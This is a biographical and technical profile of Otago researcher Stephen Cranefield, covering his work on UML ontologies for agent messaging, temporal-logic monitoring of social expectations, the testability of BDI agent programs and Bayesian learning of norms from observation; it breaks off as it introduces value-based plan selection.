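# Stephen Cranefield: information science at the University of Otago and normative multi-agent systems

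## Career at Otago and early work on agent software

Stephen Cranefield is a professor at the University of Otago in Dunedin, New Zealand, where he has worked since 1994. He studies how software agents can recognise and use social rules. His writing ranges from a 1990 thesis on planning for assembly robots to experiments with language models in the 2020s.

In his field, an agent is a program that perceives its surroundings and chooses its own actions in pursuit of goals. A multi-agent system is a set of agents, often built by different people, that interact with one another. For example, everyone in an office might have an agent that books meeting rooms for them. The office also has a rule that anyone who no longer needs a room should release it. This rule is a norm, meaning that it defines what members of a group must, may or must not do, but they are able to break it. The booking software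 doesn't prevent an agent from holding on to an empty room, though other agents may detect this and their owners may complain. In a normative multi-agent system, the designers represent norms explicitly so that agents can follow, break, learn or enforce them.

Many researchers program individual agents in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions, and call them BDI agents. One of the booking agent's beliefs is that the large room is free at ten. Its desire, or goal, is for its owner's meeting to take place. Its intention is the plan it has committed to, which is to reserve the large room and then send the invitations.

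Social rules first appeared in Cranefield's published work around 2005. Before that, he mostly worked on how programs written by different people could interpret each other's messages, which they must do before they can coordinate or follow rules.

### Education and posts

Cranefield studied mathematics and computer science at Otago and took an honours degree in mathematics, according to his Otago profile. He then went to Edinburgh for a PhD in the Department of Artificial Intelligence, which has since merged into the School of Informatics.

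In the thesis, *Planning for a Behaviour Based Robotic Assembly* (1990), Cranefield treated planning as a kind of theorem proving. He wrote formulae that joined a plan to a description of the world before and after it, and supplied the robot's basic actions as axioms. To find a plan, the program tried to prove the formula for the desired result, working backwards with inference rules that split a plan into smaller ones. A user could fix part of the plan in advance, and the program would fill in the rest. Cranefield designed the logic for robot systems such as Edinburgh's SOMASS. A 1992 conference paper, "A Logical Framework for Practical Planning", is the earliest entry in the bibliography *Stephen Cranefield*.

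After Edinburgh he held a postdoctoral fellowship in Otago's computer science department and a short-term post in computer science at Massey University, also in New Zealand. In 1994 he joined Otago's Department of Information Science, then an unusual place for research on agents. According to a note printed with *Generating Ontology-Specific Content Languages* (Cranefield and Purvis, 2001), the department was one of six in the School of Business, and its students could take information science towards a commerce, arts or science degree.

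Cranefield now belongs to the School of Computing, in the Sciences Division, according to the *Stephen Cranefield* page in the University of Otago's research archive. His affiliation seems to have changed recently, because an older Otago profile that already lists conference roles for 2024 gives him an office in the business school. It is also uncertain when he became a professor. The university's *2015 Inaugural Professorial Lectures* (2015) lists his lecture, "Building Socially Intelligent Software", for 1 December 2015. He was a professor by then, but universities often hold such lectures well after the promotion.

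### Desktop tools, databases and the Opal platform

His main collaborator in the early years was Martin Purvis, a colleague in Information Science. The *Stephen Cranefield* page of dblp, a computer-science bibliography, lists their joint papers from 1995 to 2013. Their early work together was on desktop software. Someone preparing a monthly report might take figures from a database, work on them in a spreadsheet and paste the result into a document, moving the data between programs by hand. Cranefield and Purvis proposed using agents to connect the programs instead, in papers such as "An Agent-Based Architecture for Software Tool Coordination" (1996). In 1997, with A. C. Diaz, they presented work for the same purpose on planning the sequence of steps and on matchmaking, which means finding a tool that can carry out each step. This work returned to the subject of Cranefield's thesis, applying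 it to office programs instead of a robot arm.

The NZDIS project applied agents to a larger version of this problem, querying many separate databases. Purvis, Cranefield and five colleagues presented its architecture at a conference in Hawaii in 2000, and papers in 2001 and 2003 dealt with environmental information. In *UML as an Ontology Modelling Language*, Cranefield and Purvis (1999) explained why such systems are hard to build. The databases have different owners, and a designer can assume nothing about how any of them stores its data. Sources also come and go. A user wants to ask one question in the ordinary terms of the subject, which the user may not know well at first. The system then has to break the question up and translate the parts for each source, so it needs an explicit account of what each source contains and of how these accounts relate.

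From about 2000 the group also published on agent platforms, the software that gives agents common services such as message delivery. Mariusz Nowostawski co-wrote most of these papers. Their Opal platform followed the standards of FIPA, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, which specified how agents should format and interpret messages. In 2002 the group described using Opal in Agentcities, an international test network in which agents offered information about particular cities.

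### Class diagrams as a shared vocabulary

A FIPA-style message has an outer layer that states the sender's purpose, such as informing, requesting or asking, and an inner layer with the content. The message also names an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of things in a domain and their relations, which serves as a shared vocabulary. The agents need not reason with the ontology or even have a copy of it, but by naming it they commit to using its terms in the same sense. Without that commitment, one travel agent might use "departure" to mean a time at an airport and another might use it to mean a calendar date, and both would process the message without an error.

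In the late 1990s researchers usually wrote ontologies in languages from artificial intelligence, such as the Knowledge Interchange Format, a notation for first-order logic, and description logics, more restricted languages that define concepts in terms of other concepts. In one example Cranefield and Purvis used, a team is a set of at least two members, all of them human. They did not dispute the precision of these languages, but objected that hardly anyone outside the laboratories knew them. A large and growing number of programmers already drew their designs in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), an industry standard with commercial tools. Cranefield, Haustein and Purvis (2001) repeated in *UML-Based Ontology Modelling for Software Agents* that a familiar notation would speed up adoption.

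A UML class diagram shows each kind of thing as a box with its name and attributes. Lines between boxes show relationships, and numbers at the ends of a line limit how many things can take part. A line with a hollow arrowhead means "is a kind of". In the 1999 paper, Cranefield and Purvis drew a class diagram of a classical record company's catalogue. They separated the musical work, a particular recording of it, and the disc on which the recording appears, since one recording may come out on several discs. They added formulae in UML's companion, the Object Constraint Language, for conditions that boxes and lines cannot express. One formula specifies which tracks on a disc belong to which piece. A UML object diagram shows particular instances, such as one disc and its tracks.

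This gives people a vocabulary they can read, but getting it into messages took more work. Cranefield and Purvis addressed that problem in 2002 in *A UML profile and mapping for the generation of ontology-specific content languages*. Agent programmers increasingly worked in Java, where a program handles data as structured objects, and they wanted to put such objects straight into messages. FIPA's own specification included an example of an expression for a vehicle with a colour, a top speed and an owner. The meaning of such an expression in a message is unclear. It could be a claim that a certain car is red, or part of a question about which car is red, and the agent receiving it should respond differently to each.

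Cranefield and Purvis's solution depends on whether a thing has an identity apart from its properties. Two cities are still distinct if all their recorded details match, while two street addresses with the same details are the same address. They wanted the designer of an ontology to decide this for each class, so they extended UML with labels that determine what a message may contain.

| Possible content of a message | City (has identity) | Street address (no identity) |
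|---|---|---|
| The thing itself, as a structured value | No | Yes |
| A reference to it, such as a web identifier | Yes | No |
| A statement about its properties | Yes | No |
| A description, used to ask which one is meant | Yes | Yes |

A program can derive a second set of classes from the labelled diagram, for use only in messages. It removes the constraints and makes most attributes and links optional, since an agent rarely has all the information about a city and would not need to send it all if it did. A further step produces Java code for the programmer and a matching format for transmission. Cranefield had already built a version of this last step, described in *UML and the Semantic Web* (2001), which turned a class diagram into Java classes and a schema in RDF, a web standard for describing data. In 2002 the derivation of message classes was still only a design, and the existing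 software translated ontologies directly into Java.

If a reply about a customer omits the optional hotel attribute, the recipient cannot tell whether the customer has no hotel or the sender left it out. Cranefield's earlier software dealt with this by listing in the message the properties for which information was incomplete. He and Purvis had not yet found a way to include this list in the diagrams.

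#### A trip to Melbourne

Cranefield helped to run a workshop that challenged participants to design a system of agents for booking travel (Cranefield, Finin and colleagues, 2003, *3rd Workshop on Ontologies in Agent Systems*). Only two papers addressed the challenge, one of them by Cranefield, Jin Pan and Purvis.

In their ontology, customers, consultations and places have identity, while itineraries, air journeys and hotel stays are plain values. They chose this partly for convenience, since neither agent has to keep track of itinerary codes. To query an existing itinerary, an agent has to go through the customer and the consultation.

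The customer's agent sends a query made up of linked descriptions. They describe a customer named Stephen Cranefield and his consultation, which has two requirements: a flight from Dunedin to Melbourne on 14 July 2003 and a stay in Melbourne from the 14th to the 19th. (The workshop took place in Melbourne on 15 July.) The consultation is also linked to an itinerary, with a variable in place of its details, and the agent asks for the value of that variable. The travel agent's reply repeats the description, adds reference codes for the customer and the consultation, and gives the itinerary in full. The reply can include the itinerary as a value, but it describes the hotel by its properties because the hotel has identity and so can't be sent as a value.

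Cranefield and colleagues admitted that building such a message by hand in Java is far more cumbersome than typing a line of FIPA's own content language. They argued that running code would construct most messages anyway, and that the receiving agent gains more than the sender loses because it can inspect an object's structure instead of searching through a string. This is plausible, but it rests on the design rather than on a test, as they did not compare programmers working with and without the generated classes. Their ontology was also simplified, leaving out even the price of a trip. They were building the technique into Opal at the time.

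#### What the diagrams leave out

Logic-based languages do better when a program has to reason about the ontology itself. Suppose a designer defines a day trip as a journey with no overnight stay, and then defines a "hotel day trip" as a day trip with at least one. Description logic software can work out that nothing could fit the second definition. It can also infer that one concept falls under another when nobody has stated it. Object-oriented tools of the time could not do this. The official definition of UML gave its meaning in ordinary English, so two tools could interpret the same diagram differently. The Object Constraint Language added another problem, because it is so expressive that general-purpose reasoning with it is impractical.

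Cranefield and Purvis conceded most of this in 1999. They did not recommend UML for every ontology, and said it would poorly suit medical expert systems, for example, which have to make deductions. But they argued that an information-retrieval system may only need answers to a few specific questions, such as how to get from one class in the diagram to another. Whether UML is enough therefore depends largely on how much the agents must work out for themselves. A travel agent that uses a fixed set of message types can rely on the diagram and well-written code, but an agent that has to infer how to respond to a message needs more, and the 2003 paper acknowledges that the method did not support building one.

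Later work supports the division. Sampson's *A comparison of UML and OWL in the travel domain* credited OWL, the logic-based Web Ontology Language, with well-defined semantics and known reasoning algorithms, and concluded that the two languages had grown out of different purposes. Modellers can combine their strengths by drawing a model in UML and converting it to OWL. Cranefield and Pan (2005), in *Bridging the Gap Between the Model-Driven Architecture and Ontology Engineering*, designed a tool for converting ontologies between languages. The European Union's procurement service, TED, now does something similar, perhaps independently. Its *eProcurement UML conceptual model conventions* explains that UML was chosen because it helps stakeholders agree on a common model, but warns that it provides no formal means of checking consistency. TED's *Transformation of the eProcurement UML model into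 a formal OWL ontology* gives the rules for turning the diagrams into logic.

Whatever its notation, a shared vocabulary lets a customer's agent interpret a promise to deliver tickets by Friday, but not tell that the promise has lapsed. In 2005 Cranefield turned to rules for monitoring such expectations. In a 2006 paper, Nowostawski, Purvis, Marcos de Oliveira and Cranefield added institutions (settings with their own roles and rules) to Opal.

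### Service to the research community

Cranefield's work as an organiser changed subject in the same way. He co-edited the proceedings of the ontology workshops in Montreal (2001), Bologna (2002) and Melbourne (2003), and a book, *Ontologies for Agents* (2005). After that he regularly took part in COIN, the workshop series on coordination, organizations, institutions and norms in agent systems, later renamed COINE to include ethics. It usually meets alongside the field's main conference, the International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (AAMAS).

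The University of Otago lists Cranefield as co-chair of COIN in 2011 and 2016 and of COINE in 2022 and 2024, but 2022 may be a mistake for 2020. Chairs normally edit the proceedings, and he co-edited the volumes for 2011, 2016 and 2024, as well as a joint volume for 2017 and 2020. The volume between those for 2021 and 2023 in the series has other editors.

Cranefield was publicity chair of the AAMAS conference in 2012, co-chair of its track on coordination and norms in 2021, and finance chair in 2020, 2022 and 2024. Track chairs organise the reviewing and decide which papers are accepted. He was also programme co-chair of the Australasian Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2013 and of the Australasian Web Conference in 2014.

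He has also done a great deal of reviewing and won awards for some of it. AAAI, a large general conference on artificial intelligence, named him one of six outstanding programme committee members in 2019. In 2020 the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence gave him its award for best senior programme committee member. Senior members oversee a paper's other reviewers and recommend a decision to the chairs. AAMAS had short-listed him for a similar award in 2008.

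Cranefield's more recent university profile, which includes publications up to 2026, lists him on the board of IFAAMAS, the foundation behind AAMAS, and on the editorial boards of the journal *Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* and of *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine*. From 2022 to 2024 he sat on the panel that assesses mathematical and information sciences applications to the Marsden Fund, which pays for basic research in New Zealand. He has represented Otago on the board of the country's Artificial Intelligence Researchers Association since 2021. At Otago, a panel of postgraduate students chose him as research supervisor of the year for commerce in 2012.

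## Monitoring social expectations and the limits of testing agents

Anyone may bring an agent to an open system, such as an online market, without showing its code to the other participants. The market's operator can publish a rule that sellers must deliver within three days of payment, but can't inspect every seller's agent for compliance, so the operator and the customers have to judge sellers by what they observe. Cranefield (2005) addressed this problem in *A rule language for modelling and monitoring social expectations in multi-agent systems*. He wrote that other researchers had mostly worked on proving properties of such rules in advance and had paid little attention to checking conduct while a system runs.

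Cranefield wanted software that tracks social expectations. A social expectation is a condition on future events that an agent treats as due once a triggering situation has occurred. In the market, a payment creates an expectation of delivery. The software can monitor the whole market or help one agent track the others.

### Rules and deadlines

Every rule in Cranefield's language has the same form:

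AG⁺ ∀x (φ → ψ)

Here φ is the trigger and ψ is the expectation. AG⁺ means that the rule applies at every moment of every possible future, and x stands for one or more variables, such as the customer's name, which the monitor fills in when it matches the trigger against events. The monitor must be able to determine from the past and present whether the trigger holds, but the expectation may concern the future.

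Both parts are formulae of a temporal logic, in which the same statement can be true at one time and false at another. Its main operator is "until": A holds until B happens. "B will happen at some point" is a special case, written F⁺B. Each operator also has a version that looks backwards. Cranefield combined an existing logic of this sort with another that attaches time intervals to the operators, so that a rule can include a deadline. He called the result hyMITL±. In this notation, the market's delivery rule, for a customer c and a seller s, is roughly:

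Done(c, pay) → F⁺[+0, +3 days] Done(s, deliver)

Suppose the customer pays at noon on Monday. The trigger matches, and the monitor records that delivery is due within three days. At noon on Tuesday the customer sends the seller a new phone number. This is unrelated to delivery, but the monitor updates its expectations after every event, so it now records that delivery is due within two days. If the seller delivers on Wednesday, the formula becomes true and the monitor reports that the expectation is fulfilled. If nothing more happens until the customer complains on Friday, the formula is false because the deadline passed at noon on Thursday, and the monitor reports a violation. The report comes late because the monitor checks only when it receives an event. A designer who wanted a prompt report would have to supply regular clock signals as events.

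Cranefield adapted the updating method, formula progression, from the planning program TLPlan. It works out what must be true from now on for the expectation to be met. "A until B" is met if B happens now, or if A holds now and "A until B" comes true in the rest of the interval. The monitor subtracts the elapsed time from any relative deadline and removes any part of the expectation that the latest event has settled.

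Cranefield's example was an agent that sells a weekly market report for an annual fee. The offer is open for a week, and a payment during that week creates an expectation that the seller will send a report every week for 52 weeks, or until the customer cancels. Under the formula for the weekly duty, if the seller has not sent a report since the start of the week, it will send one before the week ends. The monitor therefore has to look back as well as forward, and another operator records when the current week began.

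Cranefield's prototype of the monitor was not yet connected to an agent. It worked through a stored list of states and used whole numbers for times. The method assumes that everyone agrees on when an event took place. Cranefield suggested using the sending time in a message's header, which is accurate enough if deadlines are much longer than clock errors and delivery delays. He left detecting forged times to a separate mechanism.

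### Judging without hindsight

The prototype had a procedure for deciding when an expectation was fulfilled, but Cranefield had not defined fulfilment in the logic. He defined it with Michael Winikoff, who was then at RMIT University in Melbourne and later joined him at Otago. They presented *Verifying social expectations by model checking truncated paths* at a workshop in 2008 and published a journal version in 2011.

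The main difficulty arises when someone checks a stored record, as an auditor would. Their example is a rule that a customer who has placed an order should not place another until the first is paid for. Ordinary temporal logic uses the whole record to decide whether a statement about the future is true, so it gives the answer too early:

| Step | Event | Condition true, given the whole record? | Status, given events so far |
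|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer orders | Yes | Open |
| 2 | No order or payment | Yes | Open |
| 3 | Customer pays | Yes | Fulfilled |

With hindsight, the condition is already true at step 1, because the customer later pays before ordering again, but nobody could have known this then. If the seller also had a rule to send the goods once the expectation was fulfilled, an auditor relying on hindsight would conclude that the goods were due two steps before the payment.

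Cranefield and Winikoff solve this by cutting off the record after the step in question, which leaves a truncated path. They then apply two standards of truth from earlier work by Eisner and colleagues. A formula is strongly true if the events so far establish it, and weakly true if nothing so far contradicts it. An expectation is fulfilled when its formula is strongly true and violated when the formula's negation is strongly true. Otherwise it stays open, and progression restates it for the next step.

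If the customer orders again at step 2, this immediately violates the expectation from the first order. The second order creates its own expectation, which the payment at step 3 fulfils without undoing the earlier violation.

To implement this, they extended an existing model checker, a program that tests whether a formula holds in a given model, here the record of events. The extended program stores the strong and weak verdicts for every point at which the record might be cut. This gave them clear definitions and a well-studied framework, but the workshop version lacked the 2005 language's variables for customers and products and its clock times, so it could not directly express a three-day deadline. They planned to add real time later.

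It also did not allow one expectation to depend on another. Cranefield, Winikoff and Vasconcelos (2011) removed this restriction in *Modelling and Monitoring Interdependent Expectations* by letting a rule's trigger refer to the violation of another rule. For example, a seller who missed the delivery deadline would be expected to pay a refund.

### Avatars and football players

Cranefield tried out the monitor in Second Life, an online virtual world where people control avatars. *Monitoring Social Expectations in Second Life* (Cranefield and Li, 2009) describes the system. A script in Second Life detects what avatars do and sends the model checker a description of each state, along with the rules to monitor. The model checker reports fulfilments and violations back to the script, which displays them to the user. Cranefield and Li acknowledged that the monitor's usefulness depends on how well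 the script can detect the relevant events, which Second Life's scripting language limited.

In another project, described in *Integrating Expectation Handling into Jason*, Ranathunga, Cranefield and Purvis (2011) let individual agents use the monitor by connecting it to Jason, a widely used system for programming BDI agents (those with beliefs, desires and intentions). They added commands to start and stop monitoring an expectation. When the monitor detects a fulfilment or violation, the agent gains a new belief, and the programmer can write plans that respond to it.

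Their example is the "give and go" in football. One player passes the ball to a teammate and runs forward, expecting to get it back near the goal. The teammate has to avoid opponents, so it leaves the monitor to check whether the first player keeps advancing until reaching the penalty area. If so, the teammate returns the ball. If the runner stops or turns back, the teammate needs another tactic.

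Jason normally ignores a new belief that is identical to one the agent already has. Ranathunga and colleagues therefore labelled each violation with the state in which it happened, so that robberies in two consecutive states would count as separate violations. They put the monitor inside Jason because messages to a separate monitoring agent would slow down an agent that only needed to check its own expectations. At the time, each monitor could handle only one rule, so the system had to start a new monitor for every expectation.

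### Norms, commitments and predictions

The football player's expectation comes from an agreed tactic, while the delivery deadline is a rule of the market. Cranefield and Winikoff used the same logic for both expectations. In their account, expectations differ in how they arise, what information accompanies them, and how agents handle their fulfilment or violation.

Delivery within three days could be a norm the market imposes on all sellers. It could also be a commitment one seller has made to one customer, in which case the monitor needs to record who owes what to whom. Or the customer may have noticed that this seller's parcels always arrive within three days. The same formula covers all three cases, but a late parcel calls for a different response in each. The market might fine the seller for breaking a norm, and the customer might demand compensation for a broken promise. A customer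 who was relying only on past experience may sensibly expect less next time.

This last case is close to a plain prediction. Ranathunga and colleagues cited a definition from cognitive science in which an expectation combines a belief about the future with a goal that the belief come true. By this definition, someone who forecasts rain but doesn't care whether it comes has a prediction but no expectation. Cranefield's formulae don't represent the goal, so the agent that uses the monitor has to distinguish expectations from predictions.

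In *Agents and Expectations*, Cranefield (2013) proposed combining his logic with the event calculus, a formal way of describing how events change what is true. A designer could then define an institution's actions partly by the expectations they create, and reason about norms and commitments in a single system.

### How many ways can an agent behave?

A monitor detects misconduct only after it has happened. An agent's developers can see its code and would like some assurance before they release it, which they usually seek through testing. *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems* (Winikoff and Cranefield, 2014), which began as a 2008 working paper, examined how much assurance testing can provide.

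Winikoff and Cranefield counted the paths through BDI programs, where a path is one possible sequence of successful and failed actions. A BDI program typically has several plans for each goal, and each plan is a sequence of actions and smaller goals. In one of their examples, an agent that wants to get home can take the train, cycle or catch the bus. If it reaches the station and finds the trains delayed, that plan fails and it tries another.

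In the simplest case, a goal has two single-action plans, one for action a and one for action b. An agent that gives up after a failure has two ways to succeed and two ways to fail. If it tries the other plan instead, it has four ways to succeed: a works, b works, a fails and then b works, or b fails and then a works. It can still fail in two ways, depending on which plan it tries first.

More generally, suppose a goal has j plans, each of which can succeed in s ways and fail in f ways. The goal fails only if every plan fails, and the agent can try them in any order, so there are j! × fʲ ways to fail. To count the successes, one adds up the cases in which i plans fail before another works:

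Σ j!/(j−i−1)! × fⁱ × s, for i from 0 to j−1

A plan with k smaller goals succeeds only if all of them do. If each can succeed in S ways, the plan can succeed in Sᵏ ways. The totals for larger goals are calculated from those for the smaller goals within them, so the totals grow very quickly with each level of goals.

One program in the paper has 21 goals, 42 plans and 62 actions. Without failure recovery, it has 128 successful paths and 614 failed ones. With recovery, it has about 6.3 trillion successful paths and 18 trillion failed ones. Winikoff and Cranefield had expected a large number, but they were surprised by how much recovery increased it.

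They compared this with an ordinary program made up of simple statements and either-or choices, without loops. With 62 statements, such a program has at most about 7 billion paths, so the agent program has roughly 3,500 times as many. Even 7 billion is far too many to test, but few ordinary programs come near the maximum. Among all possible programs with seven statements, for example, the maximum is 12 paths and the average is about four.

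Recovery also makes agents reliable. In a larger program with 363 actions, if each action has a 5% chance of failing, the main goal fails 72% of the time without recovery and 0.8% of the time with it. This makes testing even harder, because most of the paths end in failure but a tester will rarely see one that does.

Winikoff and Cranefield concluded that testing a whole BDI system can't provide assurance that it will behave correctly. Testing its parts is of limited help because it is hard to reproduce every situation in which the agent might pursue a subgoal. Removing the agent's ability to recover from failure would make testing easier, but it would also remove much of the reason for using BDI agents. They saw promise in mathematical verification, though at the time it worked only for quite small systems. In the meantime, they recommended treating agents somewhat like pilots, who can't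 be tested in every situation either, and putting safeguards around the agents. An expectation monitor could be one such safeguard.

### How much depends on the test criterion

The formulae assume that every goal has the same number of usable plans and that the agent may try them in any order. Winikoff and Cranefield called these assumptions "clearly unrealistic". In practice, the conditions attached to plans would rule out many of the paths, but the analysis covers one agent pursuing one goal, and several goals at once would create more paths.

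They checked their predictions for two small programs on the commercial agent platform JACK, which produced exactly the predicted paths. They also analysed the structure of a 57-goal business-process application at Daimler and found about 1.6 trillion paths, even assuming that each of its lowest-level plans had only one action. Many paths involve an implausible number of failures, but even if at most a tenth of the actions fail, about 10⁴⁸ paths remain in the 363-action program.

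The choice of criterion matters much more. Winikoff and Cranefield required a test for every path, which is very demanding. In *BDI Agent Testability Revisited*, Winikoff (2017) used a weaker criterion called "all edges", under which the tests together must take every branch of the program at least once. He also allowed ordinary programs to include exception handlers, which are instructions for dealing with errors. The table shows the most tests an ordinary program of the same size could need if 1% of its statements were exception handlers.

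| Actions or statements | BDI program: all paths | BDI program: all edges | Ordinary program: all edges, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 2.5 × 10¹³ | 141 | 122 |
| 363 | 3.6 × 10¹⁰⁷ | 6,391 | 1,801 |
| 627 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸⁵ | 10,777 | 4,362 |
| 776 | 9.1 × 10¹⁵⁷ | 1,585 | 6,940 |

Under this standard, testing a whole agent program becomes feasible, and removing failure recovery no longer makes much difference. BDI programs still usually need more tests than ordinary ones, though the 776-action program is an exception. The claim that agents are harder to test is therefore better supported than the claim that testing them is infeasible.

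Winikoff regards all-edges coverage as a minimum, and there is good reason to require more because an agent's earlier actions can affect how a later plan turns out. For example, an agent that catches the bus after walking to the station is in a different position from one that chose the bus at the start. Tests can take every branch of a program and still miss many such combinations.

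## Learning norms from behaviour and choosing plans by values

An expectation monitor can only check rules that somebody has written down, and a newcomer to a group may not have them. For example, a visitor to a park in Second Life who finishes a drink may not know whether she can drop the cup on the grass for a cleaning robot to collect or should look for a bin. The rule may be different in the next park, or may change before her next visit. An agent in her position has to work out the norms by watching how others behave and what gets punished, which researchers call norm identification. In the talk *A Bayesian approach to learning norms from observation in multi-agent systems*, Cranefield said this is useful when agents come and go and no authority sets the norms, or when people bring unstated norms into a system by taking part in it.

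### Learning from reprimands

Tony Savarimuthu, a colleague at Otago, worked on this problem with Cranefield, Martin Purvis and Maryam Purvis. Their method starts from sanctions, the penalties or reproaches that follow when someone breaks a norm. A newcomer to a park may not know that littering is forbidden there, but can tell that one visitor is shouting at another. The offence probably happened shortly before the shout.

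In *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* (2013), Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues applied this to prohibitions. The agent records recent events, and whenever it sees a sanction, it extracts the offender's last few actions. It counts how often each action or sequence of actions appears in these extracts and keeps the common ones as candidate norms. In one worked example, the agent has seen ten sanctions and looks at the three actions before each. Eating and littering appear every time, and moving appears four times. With a threshold of 50%, the agent rules out a norm against moving. It can't tell whether the offence was eating, littering or some combination, because the offenders always did both, so it asks a nearby agent about each candidate in turn.

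Savarimuthu and colleagues pointed out that if a new agent asks another for the norms on arrival, the other agent might recite a long list of irrelevant rules, or lie. An agent that has first narrowed down the possibilities can ask a precise question, although a dishonest neighbour can still mislead it. The researchers suggested that the agent could also break a suspected rule and see what happens.

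Obligations are harder to identify because the offence is something that did not happen. In 2010 the same four researchers simulated a restaurant in which waiters sometimes reproached customers who left without tipping. The agent compared visits that ended in a sanction with those that did not. If the sanctioned customers paid and left, while others paid, tipped and left, the missing tip is the likely offence. Tipping was the agent's sole candidate 5% of the time when it considered just the last event before a sanction, and 85% of the time when it considered the last five.

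Consulting others also spread the norms quickly. In one simulated park, four of the 100 agents punished littering. All the agents had identified the norm by round 7 if they could consult anyone who already knew it, but not until round 91 if they could consult only the punishers.

The method needs sanctions that are frequent, prompt and visible. A driver who gets a ticket two days after speeding has done many other things in between, and an observer can't see people quietly lowering their opinion of someone. Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith (2018), in *Monitoring norms*, point out that some social norms involve no sanctions, and that sanctions generally work best in small groups whose members deal with one another repeatedly.

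The method also works poorly when everyone obeys the norm, because nobody is reprimanded and a newcomer has nothing to learn from. An agent that already knows the norm may delete it, because it periodically drops norms for which it no longer sees sanctions. Savarimuthu and colleagues noted that such an agent could relearn the norm after someone punished the agent. That may be acceptable for littering, but not where a single violation does serious harm.

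### Learning from good behaviour as well

Nir Oren of the University of Aberdeen and Felipe Meneguzzi, who worked in Brazil, had started from compliance instead. Their method treated places that agents always visited on the way to their goals as signs of obligations, and places they always avoided as signs of prohibitions. In its simplest form, it assumed that everyone obeyed. They then worked with Cranefield and Savarimuthu on *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016), which presented a method that could learn from both compliance and violations.

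The agent compares each candidate norm with the hypothesis that there are no norms. After every observation it applies Bayes' rule in odds form:

odds after = odds before × P(observation | norm) / P(observation | no norms)

The more familiar form of the rule requires a complete set of hypotheses, exactly one of which is true. Norms don't fit this because several may hold at once and two may be equivalent. If there are only two roads to a town, forbidding one has the same effect as requiring the other. The odds form avoids the problem because it compares only two hypotheses at a time.

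This example uses figures that are not from the paper. A newcomer watches travellers choose between two equally good routes, one along the coast and one inland. She thinks there is a 10% chance that a norm forbids the coast road, or odds of 1 to 9. If the norm exists, travellers ignore it 10% of the time, and when they do, they pick a route at random.

- With the norm, a traveller goes inland with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. Without it, the probability is 0.5. Each inland trip therefore multiplies the odds by 1.9.
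- After four inland trips the odds are 1/9 × 1.9⁴, or about 1.45. The probability of the norm has risen to about 59%.
- The fifth traveller takes the coast road. This has probability 0.05 with the norm and 0.5 without it, so the odds fall to about 0.145 and the probability to about 13%.

Sanctions provide separate evidence. In their experiments, Cranefield and colleagues assumed that others notice 99% of violations and punish 99% of those they notice, with a 1% chance of punishment unrelated to any norm. Under these assumptions, a reprimand for the fifth traveller would be about 98 times as likely if the norm existed as if it did not, and would raise the newcomer's estimate of the probability that the norm exists to about 93%. If nobody reacted, the estimate would fall below 1%.

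Cranefield and colleagues ran their experiments on a random network of 35 places. The norms governed movement through it, for example by requiring travellers to pass through a certain place or forbidding a move from one place to another. The learner scored every norm that its language could express for this network and then obeyed the highest-ranked ones, even if the hypothesis that there were no norms was still more likely. This policy was cautious and might lead the learner to avoid routes that were allowed.

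They judged the learner by its behaviour rather than by whether it had identified the right norms. Precision is the share of its chosen routes that complied with the real norms, and recall is the share of permitted routes that it still treated as permitted. They compared the method with Savarimuthu's data mining approach and Oren and Meneguzzi's plan recognition approach. The table gives average precision and recall after 20 observations.

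| Chance that a traveller disregards the norms | Bayesian method | Data mining | Plan recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65% / 96% | 45% / 5% | 0% / 0% |
| 30% | 67% / 85% | 5% / 1% | 0% / 0% |
| 60% | 62% / 81% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| 100% | 57% / 74% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The Bayesian method clearly did best, but more than a third of the learner's routes after 20 observations still broke a norm. Cranefield and colleagues thought the older methods failed because they inferred too many norms and so ruled out permitted routes. That explanation fits plan recognition, which inferred 25 to 27 norms on average, better than it fits data mining. Data mining inferred 8 to 17, fewer than the 18 or so that the Bayesian learner obeyed, and may have picked the wrong ones. The researchers also acknowledged that they wrote the test norms in the Bayesian method's language rather than that of the older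 methods, which gave it some advantage.

The benefit of sanctions is less clear. According to the paper's conclusion, they substantially improved recall, but in the experiment where travellers disregarded the norms 30% of the time, sanctions improved precision and made recall worse. The method also assumes that the observer knows where each traveller is going and which routes are available. This is reasonable for public transport, where anyone can look up the timetable, but harder to justify for strangers whose purposes are unknown.

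### Searching an endless list of norms

The 2016 method needs a finite list of candidate norms before it starts, which excludes norms whose conditions can contain further conditions without limit. In *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling*, Cranefield and Dhiman (2021) replaced the list with a grammar, a set of rules for building norms from smaller parts, and attached a probability to each choice.

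They tested it on a simulated robot arm that clears coloured blocks from part of a table divided into three zones. The grammar can produce quite intricate norms. For example, if the robot moves a round block and then a green square one to zone 2, and next moves a blue triangle, it must put the triangle in zone 3.

The program can't score every such norm, so it samples them using Markov chain Monte Carlo. It starts with a random norm and repeatedly replaces part of it with something newly generated from the grammar. It is more likely to keep a change if the new norm explains the robot's moves better or if the grammar makes that norm more probable. Over many steps, each norm's share of the sample approximates its probability given the observations.

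The method favours simpler norms because each extra part lowers a norm's probability under the grammar. Suppose one candidate contains the obligation about blue triangles, and another adds a permission to put green triangles in zone 1. The obligation never restricted green triangles, so both candidates explain the robot's moves equally well, and the shorter one is more probable.

Cranefield and Dhiman adapted the search from earlier work on generating computer programs. They made it favour norms relevant to the task and added a check on whether searches from different starting points had converged. The method correctly identified the norm behind the simulated behaviour. The observer still has to know or accurately estimate how often the robots break the norm. Someone also has to write the grammar, and a learner cannot discover a norm about weight if its grammar covers only colour, shape and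 position.

### Choosing a meal

An agent that knows the norms may still have several permitted plans to choose from. BDI programmers often choose by listing the plans in order of priority. In *No Pizza for You* (2017), Cranefield and Winikoff, with Virginia Dignum, then at TU Delft, and Frank Dignum, then at Utrecht University, proposed choosing by values instead. A value is a lasting concern such as health or wealth.

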